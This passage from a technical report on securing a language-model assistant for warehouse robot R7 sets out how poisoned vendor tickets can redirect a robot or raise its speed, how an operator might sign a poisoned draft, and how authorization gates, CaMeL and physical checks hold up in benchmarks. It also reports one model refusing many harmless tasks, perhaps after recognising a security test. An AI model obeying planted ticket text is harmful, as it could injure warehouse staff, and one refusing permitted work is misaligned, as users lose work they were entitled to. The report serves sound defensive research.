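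These results show that a 1% success rate on a public set of attacks is not enough evidence that it is safe to let the assistant start motion. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless or opportunistic attackers. For R7, a filter that caught their attacks without delaying too many real tickets would be worth having.

### Frontier models in 2026

The newest models resist planted instructions much better than the models used in most of the robot experiments. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition on indirect prompt injection, with contributors from the security company Gray Swan, the UK and US government AI institutes, and several model developers. Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models.

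Anthropic gives results for this benchmark in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. The previous Opus model, 4.8, had rates of 0.5% for a single attempt and 5.5% within 15. The rates for Opus 5 are low, but the benchmark replays attacks that people had developed against other models, so nobody had adjusted them to Opus 5.

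The card also reports adaptive tests, in which the attacker gets 200 attempts per scenario for coding and computer use, and ten for web browsing. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
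| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models at coding but among the least resistant at browsing, so a low attack success rate on one kind of work does not reliably predict the rate on another. None of these tests involved a robot or a warehouse. The coding attacker had also trained on earlier models, so the low coding rates partly reflect how poorly its methods transferred to newer ones.

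Additional safeguards usually lowered attack success rates. Anthropic's probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, cut the rate in coding tests of Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. The reduction depended heavily on the safeguard version. In Anthropic's browser tests of the older Opus 4.5, the old safeguards lowered the rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. For browsing with Opus 5, Anthropic combined the probes with a check on outgoing tool calls, and no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios.

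The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that last result and notes that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. With no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2.3%, by the same calculation as for the 20 harmless messages. The attackers were professional testers with ten attempts per scenario, and a longer campaign aimed at the safeguards themselves might succeed more often.

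Comparing suppliers is difficult. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in one section, on known attacks against connectors, and scored resistance instead of attack success. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for GPT-5.6 against direct attacks and higher rates against attacks that came through tools and outside content, as in the case of R7's ticket. All these figures predate the model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

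Another reason for caution is that the Gray Swan scenarios involve leaking private data, destroying files, compromising systems and spending money without permission. A model can learn to be suspicious of such requests wherever they appear. But sending a tote to Bay 5 is an everyday request, and Claude was weakest against the false values in Watson and colleagues' factory documents, which looked similarly ordinary. The rate for R7 is probably above 0.2%, but an integrator would have to measure it.

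### One planted ticket or a hundred

A small rate per ticket can add up. If each planted ticket succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tickets is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100,

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the chance of at least one successful injection below 5% over 100 planted tickets, the per-ticket success rate p would have to be at most about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. This calculation counts only planted tickets, so a warehouse that receives 100 ordinary tickets a day does not face this risk every day. But an attacker with a vendor account can easily file many planted tickets.

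The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but measured results differ from its predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The table's other rows use figures from July's system card, again without additional safeguards.

| Test | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
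|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) |

Repeated attempts succeeded less often than predicted in every row, mainly because some situations are much more vulnerable than others. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, an average of 0.54%. Each of the 14 scenarios had 200 attempts, and all the successes were in one scenario, so the success rate was about 7.5% there and zero in the other 13. R7's assistant might likewise resist every injection in tickets about wheels but be vulnerable to injections in tickets about closed bays.

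Identical texts mostly get the same response, as they did in Dorzhiev's tests, so an attacker whose ticket fails may gain little by sending a hundred copies of it. A supervisor who notices an odd ticket may also block the account before the rest arrive.

Other dependencies between attempts favour the attacker. An attacker who can see the results learns from each failure, so later tickets are more likely to succeed than the first. If the assistant saves a false note after one success, the attack can recur without another ticket.

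Many sites may also use the same model and software, so their failures would be linked. Suppose 100 warehouses each receive one planted ticket with a 1% chance of sending a robot to the wrong bay. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one robot is misdirected, usually only one or two. If all 100 sites share the same weakness and receive the same text, there is a 99% chance that no robots are misdirected and a 1% chance that all 100 are. The expected number of misdirected robots is one in both cases, but a supplier responsible for all 100 sites would have to prepare for them very differently.

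## Tests of authorization outside the language model

Filters and training lower the chance that a planted ticket changes R7's tool call. An authorization gate checks the call after the model produces it, so its decision doesn't depend on how persuasive the ticket was. Chepuri and Srivastava built such a gate for AuthGuard-R and published their tests in September 2026. They assume an attacker who controls the planner but lacks the operator's signing key and can't tamper with the gate, its clock or the robot's position estimate.

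### From a request to a signed mission

The operator types a request, and a program called the mission compiler turns it into a form with fixed fields. R7's form lists the permitted action (transport) and the six values of its approved job, from the robot's name to the 14:30 expiry time. The form also has a version number and a single-use number called a nonce, and it can contain conditions, such as a minimum battery level. If a protected field is missing or ambiguous, the compiler must prompt the operator to supply or clarify it. For example, it can't accept "the office" as a destination until the operator specifies which office.

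The operator reviews the form and signs it with a private key. The signature of mission M is

σ = Sign(H(tag ‖ Encode(M)))

where Encode writes the fields in one standard order, the tag marks the result as a robot mission, and H is a hash function, which reduces the text to a short fingerprint. If someone changes Bay 3 to Bay 5 afterwards, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches. The software keeps the operator's original sentence for later explanation, but only the signed fields control the robot.

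Chepuri and Srivastava give every value that reaches the planner a provenance label: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieval, memory or model. The label records where the value entered the system, not whether it is true. They label each field separately because a single prompt can mix a signed mission with a stranger's words, so one trust score for the whole prompt would be wrong for part of it. In their tests, software outside the model assigned the labels and ignored any claims about sources in the model's output.

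Planners propose actions in many formats, including JSON, Python and free text. Another program converts each proposal into a typed action with fixed fields for the action type, object, pick-up point, destination, numerical values, tool and provenance. It must not guess, so if a proposal refers to a tote that doesn't exist, the program rejects the action instead of substituting the closest match.

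### Both gates must accept

The authorization gate checks the signature, the expiry time, whether the mission is still active, and whether it belongs to this robot. It then compares the typed action with the mission. An action a in state s at time t is authorised only if every individual check C₁ to Cₘ succeeds:

Auth(M, a, s, t) = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₘ

A separate safety gate examines whether the action is physically safe. If G_A and G_S are the two gates' decisions, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject, the rule for execution is

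Exec(s, a, t) = G_A(s, a, t) ∧ G_S(s, a)

An action passes only if both gates accept it. Risky actions can also require approval from several people. The model can't avoid this approval by describing an action more mildly, because the risk score uses the typed action.

If the gate encounters an error, such as a missing field or an unreadable mission record, it rejects the action. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against letting the controller accept the model's raw commands when the gate's program crashes, a common mistake that defeats this rule. They also keep a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping, under a separate policy. R7 must still be able to brake if its mission expires in the middle of an aisle.

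The gate logs every decision with a hash of the previous record, so the company can detect later changes to the log if it stores the latest hash elsewhere.

### The three altered calls, field by field

The table compares the signed mission with the three calls that a poisoned ticket might produce. The safety gate in this example checks calls only against R7's fixed limit of 1.2 metres per second.

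| Field | Signed mission | Call with Bay 5 | Call with 1.0 m/s | Call with 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | R7 | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Action | Transport | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Object | Tote 14 | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Pick-up point | Dock A | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Destination | Bay 3 | Fails | Matches | Matches |
| Speed | At most 0.8 m/s | Within limit | Fails | Fails |
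| Time | Before 14:30 | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit |
| Authorization gate | | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Safety gate alone | | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The gate compares each value with the mission, so it doesn't need to trace Bay 5 to a sentence in the ticket. If a vendor's warning about the wheel led the assistant to request 0.5 metres per second, the gate would allow the call, because the mission sets only a maximum speed.

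Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker can get an unauthorised action past the gate only by forging a signature or finding two missions with the same hash, both of which are practically impossible. The proof assumes that the gate's code is correct and its inputs are accurate. If the positioning software reports that the robot is in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the gate can approve an action in the wrong room. A person who edits the warehouse map so that "Bay 3" refers to the location of Bay 5 could also misdirect R7 without changing the mission.

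### What AuthGuard-R's tests measured

Chepuri and Srivastava began without a language model. They wrote 11 unauthorised actions by hand, including a changed destination, a finished mission used again and one robot's mission presented to another, plus seven harmless actions. All 11 went through with no defence, and again with only the safety gate. With both gates, none did, and the seven harmless actions all passed. (The published breakdown by attack class adds up to ten actions, not 11.)

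The team chose actions that would pass the safety gate, so the gate's result looks worse than it is. The test doesn't measure how often safe actions are unauthorised in practice or how well the gate works.

The gate rejected none of the seven legitimate actions, but with so small a sample the true rate of false rejections could be as high as about 35%, by the same calculation as for Dorzhiev's 20 harmless messages. The actions were also written by hand, so the test doesn't show whether the gate would reject a legitimate action because a model formatted it badly.

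The team then ran 240 trials with two live planners, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B. In each trial, the planner received a task and a planted observation from an untrusted channel, such as camera text, an audio transcript or a printed note. Each planner faced six classes of attack, with ten trials per class in each of two versions. In one version, the team used fixed templates and strengthened them over up to three rounds. In the adaptive version, a second copy of the same model rewrote the planted text after seeing the planner's response.

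A planner "complied" if it produced an action that changed a protected field of the mission. In the table, changed goals are the closest equivalent to Bay 5, and raised parameters to a higher speed.

| Planner | Attack text | Complied, all classes | Changed goal | Raised parameter | Rejected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 11 of 11 |
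| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 (83.3%) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 (60.0%) | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 36 of 36 |

The planners complied with the injected instructions 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 actions. Haiku mostly resisted attempts to change the goal but readily swapped one object for another, which accounted for 17 of its 23 violations. Adaptive text worked less well than the templates against Qwen, perhaps because small models aren't very good at writing attacks.

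The 109 rejections are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because the gate follows fixed rules and returns the same result whenever it receives the same action in the same state. Repeating a comparison of "Bay 5" with "Bay 3" therefore adds little evidence. The gate's mistakes are more likely to come from badly written missions or badly translated actions.

The team found one such mistake in an early run with Claude. The robot was supposed to return to base only when a trusted reading showed a low battery, but the policy omitted this condition, so the gate accepted an unauthorised return. After the team added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. The perfect score was therefore achieved with a policy that its developers had corrected after it failed. R7's integrator would need to find missing conditions before an attacker does, for example by asking warehouse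 staff to list when each permitted action would be unwelcome.

All these tests used a Python program of about 1,800 lines that compares symbolic actions. The program was not connected to ROS 2 or a simulator, and no robot moved.

### Keeping the ticket away from the planner

In AuthGuard-R, the planner reads the ticket and the gate checks the planner's output. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, prevents the planner from reading the ticket. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL uses two language models, following a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model sees only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns specific information, but it has no tools. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

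R7's plan might look like this, where `ask_reader` sends a question to the quarantined model:

```
ticket = read_ticket("R7")
forbidden = ask_reader("Does this ticket forbid the job?", ticket)
if forbidden == "no":
    start_job("R7", "tote 14", "Dock A", "Bay 3", 0.8, "14:30")
else:
    ask_operator(ticket)
```

The vendor's text can switch the answer between "yes" and "no", which determines whether R7 starts or the operator gets a question. It can't change the destination, because the privileged model wrote "Bay 3" before anyone opened the ticket. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property "control-flow integrity", meaning that untrusted data can select among the branches of a plan but can't add new ones. They call the remaining influence "branch steering".

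A fixed plan does not fully protect the robot if one of the plan's values comes from the ticket. Suppose the operator wants R7 to respect any speed restriction, and the plan gets the number from the quarantined model. An attacker can then supply 2.0 without changing the program. CaMeL addresses this by tagging each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a developer-written policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

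This is a form of information-flow control, in which software tracks how data from one source affects later values and actions. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another system, FIDES, attaches confidentiality and integrity labels and enforces them while the agent runs. Confidentiality labels limit where secrets can go. Integrity labels matter more for R7 because they limit what untrusted text can affect.

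Nikolaou and colleagues' system ranks sources by trust and gives each computed value the least trusted label among its inputs. The expression min(0.8, ticket speed) would therefore count as untrusted, although it can never exceed 0.8. A policy that refused every untrusted speed would block the vendor's legitimate warning about the wheel. For the speed field, a limit like AuthGuard-R's works better, and a developer could write it as a CaMeL policy.

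CaMeL's tracking can also miss a dependency when untrusted text decides whether a line of the program runs, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), as cited by Peters-Gill and colleagues. For example, if a ticket determines whether the plan replaces Bay 3 with Bay 4, and the destination stays at Bay 3, the destination may keep its trusted label even though the ticket influenced the outcome.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software converts the plan, written as a program, into a diagram of possible states and searches it for a path that breaks a rule, for example by taking a certain action without the required approval. If the software finds one, the model gets a description of the faulty path and tries to repair the plan. Early checks could be particularly useful for robots, because a call refused halfway through a job might leave R7 in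 an aisle with tote 14 on board. The method sometimes rejects a safe plan because it considers loop behavior that would not occur.

### Security and useful work on AgentDojo

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations of an ordinary task and an attacker's goal. A program inspects the simulated accounts afterwards to check whether the agent completed the task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. "Useful work" here means the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

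*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at a comparable level of useful work. The latest results are as good on security but show a greater loss of useful work. *SPA* (August 2026) reported results for another design that fixes the plan first. Without information-flow checks, the design completed 53.0% of ordinary tasks, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. With the checks, no attack succeeded, but ordinary-task completion fell by nearly half, to 29.0%.

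In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues reported tests on MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of AgentDojo, which divides the tools among specialised agents under one coordinator. They first showed that CaMeL can fail in this arrangement even if every agent uses it. The coordinator asked one agent for job applicants' details and pasted a summary into its instruction to a second agent, which was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. The second agent treated the whole instruction as trusted and also emailed the details to an outsider named in the planted text. The team calls this boundary laundering.

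Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the ticket or web page the data came from never reaches the receiving planner. A fleet assistant that passes ticket summaries to a dispatch agent would need the same separation.

The table gives attack success over 949 trials per cell and useful work over 97 tasks without an attack. Each cell lists the rates without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

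| Model | Attack success | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |

With CaMeL, GPT-4.1 gained the most security but lost more than two thirds of its useful work. GPT-5.5 lost about 21 percentage points of useful work with no measured gain in security, since no attack had succeeded against it without CaMeL. CaMeL may still be useful for GPT-5.5, because the benchmark uses known attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that adaptive testers have succeeded against every frontier model in a large competition. Fable 5's figures are lower partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps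 because it recognised the setting as a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its useful work fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

CaMeL ran in these experiments without any policies on the values passed to tools, so the results show only the effect of separating plan from data. Adding a policy to protect R7's speed and destination might block more attacks, but it might also block more useful work.

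The same team measured task completion on AssetOpsBench, where agents answer questions about industrial equipment such as chillers. GPT-5.5 completed 87.5% of the tasks without CaMeL and 79.5% with multi-CaMeL, while Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.9%. In some failures, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a similar one, and the fixed plan continued with it. In a warehouse, the same kind of failure could lead R7's plan to start the job after reading another robot's clean ticket, unless the plan checked the robot's number first.

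None of this work ran CaMeL or information-flow control on a robot, even in simulation. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey from August 2026, describes robot input defences that mostly rely on filters and prompts. It recommends moving towards robots that record each source's authority and the actions that source may influence. R7's assistant might be a fairly easy place to start, because it only chooses jobs and leaves obstacles to the navigation software. A robot whose language model picks every movement would have to change its plan much more often.

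### When Bay 3 really is closed

Suppose oil has spilled in Bay 3, and a technician writes in the ticket that the bay is closed and deliveries should go to Bay 5. The message is true, and the assistant should not ignore it.

Designs with a fixed plan perform poorly when an agent must change its plan to follow a helpful instruction that it finds during a task. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 tasks of this kind for *AgentDyn*, and they estimate that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a change. With GPT-4o and no defence, the agent completed 53.3% of the new tasks, and 37.8% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of four models, but stopped every attack. DRIFT, which makes an initial plan but has a second check that can approve changes, completed 30.0% of the tasks with GPT-4o and let 0.8% of attacks through.

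CaMeL's score of zero overstates the problem for R7. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents kept stopping to ask. In a warehouse, the assistant may be right to stop and ask.

With AuthGuard-R, the assistant can relay the technician's report of the closure and propose Bay 5, but the gate rejects the new destination because the mission specifies Bay 3. The operator checks a camera or calls someone near the bay, then signs a new version of the mission that specifies Bay 5. The system marks the old version as superseded, and R7 sets off on the operator's command alone.

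The gate would reject a false closure notice in the same way, because it cannot check whether Bay 3 is closed. A fair test would therefore pair each false notice with a genuine change that the operator signs, and would count blocking the signed change as a failure. Chepuri and Srivastava propose such pairs but give no separate results for them.

The drawback is the wait for an operator, which could be a nuisance if bays close several times a day. AuthGuard-R also allows alternatives inside a signed mission, for example "Bay 3, or Bay 4 if Bay 3 is closed". An attacker who can make the system treat Bay 3 as closed can then choose between the two bays, which is branch steering again, but still can't choose Bay 5. The operator could reduce that influence by requiring a trusted sensor to confirm the closure. An approval for "any free bay" would remove the wait, but would let a ticket's author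 choose from nearly the whole warehouse.

### A poisoned draft with a valid signature

The gate protects R7 only if the signed mission matches what the operator wants. Chepuri and Srivastava allow a language model to propose the mission's fields, provided that the form passes fixed format checks and the operator confirms it. A poisoned ticket can therefore influence the proposed fields before the mission is signed.

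Suppose the operator asks the assistant to prepare the job described in R7's ticket. The assistant reads the planted text and drafts a mission with Bay 5 as the destination. The form is complete and Bay 5 exists, so the mission passes the format checks. The operator, who has 30 other jobs to release, signs it.

The assistant then sends a tool call for Bay 5. The signature is valid, the robot and tote match, and the destination in the call is the same as the one in the mission. The route is physically safe. Both gates return 1:

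Exec = 1 ∧ 1 = 1

Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that their system will enforce a wrong destination if an operator confirms it. If robot R7 delivers tote 14 to the wrong bay as a result, the security proof still holds, because nobody forged a signature or went beyond the mission.

Signing also erases the record of where the value came from. AuthGuard-R labels a destination inside a verified mission "operator" or "supervisor", even though a vendor supplied this one. This resembles boundary laundering, with a person in place of the second agent. An investigator would find an intact log and an authentic signature, and might reasonably blame the operator for a typing error.

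A more careful attacker could leave Bay 3 in the draft and add Bay 5 as a permitted alternative, or raise the speed limit from 0.8 to 1.2. The job would look right at a glance, and a later ticket could use the extra permission.

The compiler would prevent much of this by building the mission from the operator's words before the assistant opens the ticket, or by copying the destination from the warehouse's transport order if vendors can't edit that order. Multi-CaMeL's rule for instructions could also apply to missions, so that no protected field may depend on a tool's output. If the operator hasn't named a bay, the software would then ask for one instead of accepting the model's suggestion.

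Some companies will want drafts from tickets anyway, because retyping details is slow and introduces errors. The signing screen should then show the source next to each value, such as "Bay 5, from the vendor's message", and highlight any permission that is wider than in the previous job of the same kind. Software has to carry those labels from the ticket to the screen, since a model misled by the ticket can't be relied on to report its sources. A busy operator still might not notice the labels.

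Neither Chepuri and Srivastava nor Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the case in which a person signs a poisoned draft. An integrator could test the drafting step, before anyone signs, without volunteers. The integrator would give the assistant several hundred requests with clean and poisoned tickets, then count the drafts in which a protected field contains a value, or a wider permission, that the operator never supplied.

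## Tests of physical safety checks

If an operator signs a poisoned draft, the authorization gate lets the job through. R7's physical safety checks still apply, because they don't depend on who requested a movement or why. They can keep R7 below a set speed and stop it in front of a person even when an attacker has chosen the destination.

| Check | What it does | Most that the assistant should be able to do |
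|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Keeps R7 at or below 1.2 m/s | Request a lower speed for one job |
| Force limit | Caps how hard a machine can press on a person or object | Read the setting |
| Forbidden area | Keeps R7 out of places marked on its map | Suggest a new forbidden area to staff |
| Collision avoidance | Slows R7 or steers it around obstacles | Report an obstacle |
| Protective stop | Stops R7 automatically when a sensor detects someone too close | Report the stop, but not restart R7 |
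| Emergency stop | Stops R7 when a person presses a button | Report the stop, but not restart R7 |

### Safety-rated functions and ordinary software

A check is safety-rated if engineers have designed it to keep protecting people after a component fails and have verified it against a machinery standard. ISO 10218-1:2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers industrial robots in workplaces closed to the public. Its safety functions include emergency and protective stops, speed monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. A driverless vehicle such as R7 would normally come under ISO 3691-4 instead, but the same distinction between safety-rated functions and ordinary software applies.

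The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The older edition also set one reliability level for all safety-related controls. The new edition largely replaces it with a separate level for each function, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on machinery rules. One accepted minimum, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, is a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that rate, a function running continuously would fail dangerously about once every 258 years.

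Ordinary software checks have no such verified failure rate. R7's navigation software may avoid obstacles reliably for years, but if it shares a computer with the assistant's tools, a single crash or wrong tool call could disable it.

Even the 258-year figure covers only equipment faults, not deliberate changes to the settings. ROSA and ROS MCP Server both let a model set parameters. If R7's top speed were an ordinary ROS 2 parameter, a poisoned ticket could lead the assistant to raise it to 2.0 metres per second and start the job at that speed. The assistant must therefore not be able to change the speed and force limits, the map of forbidden areas, the sensor's detection zone or the reset after a stop. The same applies to data these checks rely on, such as the load's weight, because a heavier robot may need more room to stop. Chepuri and Srivastava likewise place the safety gate and emergency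 controller outside the planner's control.

### How far R7 travels before it stops

R7's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the time between detecting a person and starting to brake, and a the deceleration. With assumed values of t = 0.2 s and a = 1 m/s², the approved speed of 0.8 metres per second gives

d = 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48 m

The last column of the table assumes that a person steps out from behind a shelf 0.6 metres ahead and stands still.

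| Tool call | Effect of the 1.2 m/s limit | Stopping distance | Person 0.6 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay 5 at 0.8 m/s | None | 0.48 m | R7 stops 0.12 m short |
| Bay 3 at 1.0 m/s | None | 0.70 m | R7 hits the person at about 0.45 m/s |
| Bay 3 at 2.0 m/s, if R7 refuses the job | Blocks the job | None | R7 never sets off |
| Bay 3 at 2.0 m/s, if R7 slows down | Cuts the speed to 1.2 m/s | 0.96 m | R7 hits the person at about 0.85 m/s |

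At 2.0 metres per second, R7 would need 2.4 metres to stop. The speed limit holds it to 1.2 metres per second, but at that speed R7 still needs twice the approved stopping distance and hits the person faster than it should have been driving.

A limit on stopping distance would work better near the shelf. Solving the equation for speed gives

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

so a limit of 0.6 metres allows at most 0.91 metres per second. R7 could drive at 0.8 but not at 1.0. The limit has to reflect the actual floor, however. If spilled oil halves the deceleration, R7 needs 0.8 metres to stop even at the approved speed. None of these limits would prevent a delivery to Bay 5.

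### Rules grounded in the robot's surroundings

A slow movement can also be harmful, for example if a robot pushes a shelf onto someone. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a planner's proposed actions against the robot's surroundings.

A designer first gives RoboGuard a few general rules, such as not harming anyone and avoiding hazardous areas, along with a list of the robot's functions. While the robot works, a separate language model applies these rules to a map of nearby regions and objects. It writes specific restrictions in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. A rule against harming people might become a ban on driving to the region where somebody is standing. The restrictions from all n rules form one condition:

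φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Conventional software checks each plan against the safety restrictions, φ_safe, and replaces any plan that violates them. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the restrictions. The remaining failures occur when restrictions are missing or wrong, which can happen when the model has to recognise that a hammer can also be a weapon.

The team tested RoboGuard against jailbreaks of a GPT-4o planner, using 70 requests in three simulated environments, or 210 trials per attack. The strongest attack prepared in advance succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it succeeded in 5.2% of trials. On a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, all 35 jailbreaks worked without RoboGuard and none with it.

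The robot also completed all ten harmless tasks, both in simulation and on the Jackal. With only ten tasks, however, the true rate of blocking harmless tasks could be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for RIPA's filter.

### Calculating where the robot could go

Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, use geometry instead of a second language model. Their software calculates a reachable set for each step of a plan, which contains every position the robot could occupy given the uncertainty in its movement. The team estimated that uncertainty from 600 steps of driving data recorded in an empty area. A plan passes if no reachable set Rⱼ overlaps the obstacles X:

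Rⱼ ∩ X = ∅ for every step j

If there is an overlap, the software adjusts the speed and steering commands. If it can't find a safe adjustment in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan. Every accepted plan ends with a stop, so the robot always has a safe way to finish.

GPT-4o steered a simulated TurtleBot3 and a small physical car under this check, and neither hit anything. The tests had no attacker, and Hafez and colleagues do not report the number of runs, the collision rate without the check, or how often the check altered a harmless plan. Their proof also assumes that the robot senses every obstacle instantly and that obstacles stay still, but people walk around in R7's aisle.

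Each check took 0.04 to 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. If R7 waited the full 0.22 seconds before braking, its stopping distance at 0.8 metres per second would grow from 0.48 to about 0.66 metres, and it would hit the person by the shelf. A safety-rated sensor that triggers the brakes directly avoids that delay.

### PROTEA's step-by-step review

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian et al., 2026) addresses plans in which each action looks harmless but the sequence is dangerous. In one example, a household robot pours bleach into a cup, carries the cup to a table, and later serves coffee in it. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then has a language model judge one action at a time. After each accepted action, another model call updates the description, so the judge can take the bleach in the cup into account.

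The team took 750 harmless plans from VirtualHome and created harmful versions by inserting actions from a set of 91 harmful behaviours. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which the same model judged the whole plan at once. The table gives recall (the share of harmful plans caught) and precision (the share of alarms that were correct).

| Judge model | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
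|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

For these three models, the step-by-step review caught almost no additional harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. For instance, the judges flagged a robot for approaching a bin before it had thrown anything away. PROTEA did help three other models that had missed many harmful plans, including Phi-4, which caught only 50.7% when it judged whole plans.

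Altaweel and colleagues do not give the share of harmless plans that PROTEA blocked, which would matter most to a warehouse. If half the test plans had been harmless, Grok's figures would imply that PROTEA blocked

0.946 × (1/0.689 − 1) ≈ 43%

of them, compared with about 7% for the whole-plan method. The team also ran a harmful plan on a real robot, which threw away a container of medicine. This showed that the plan was physically possible, but did not measure how well PROTEA prevents such plans.

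### What carries over to a poisoned ticket

PROTEA is designed mainly to counter jailbreaks and backdoored planners, such as the one in *MuTRAP* (2025) that is meant to add harmful steps to a plan. A poisoned ticket could add the same steps to the plan of a model without a backdoor. PROTEA examines the plan, so it could catch these steps in either case, as could RoboGuard or the reachability check.

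Unlike a backdoor in the planner, which leaves the description of the surroundings intact, a ticket may also influence the checker, because planted text may get into an object's name or a bay's status. RoboGuard's rule-writing model never receives the user's request, but it does receive the map as text, and Ravichandran and colleagues warn that a severely corrupted map would cause safety failures. Liu and colleagues' false facts entered planners through this kind of description. An integrator should build the checker's map from trusted sensors and keep ticket text out of it. The reachability check is less exposed because it works with positions and speeds, though false obstacle data would still cause errors.

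Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. PROTEA's judge receives the possible actions, the state of the room, the current action and the history, but not the user's order, so it cannot tell whether a tote should go to Bay 3 or Bay 5. Among PROTEA's six types of harm, the judges had the most trouble with the loss of important items such as keys and wallets, where each action looks ordinary. A tote delivered to the wrong bay would probably be even harder to detect.

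### Warnings that keep a robot stopped

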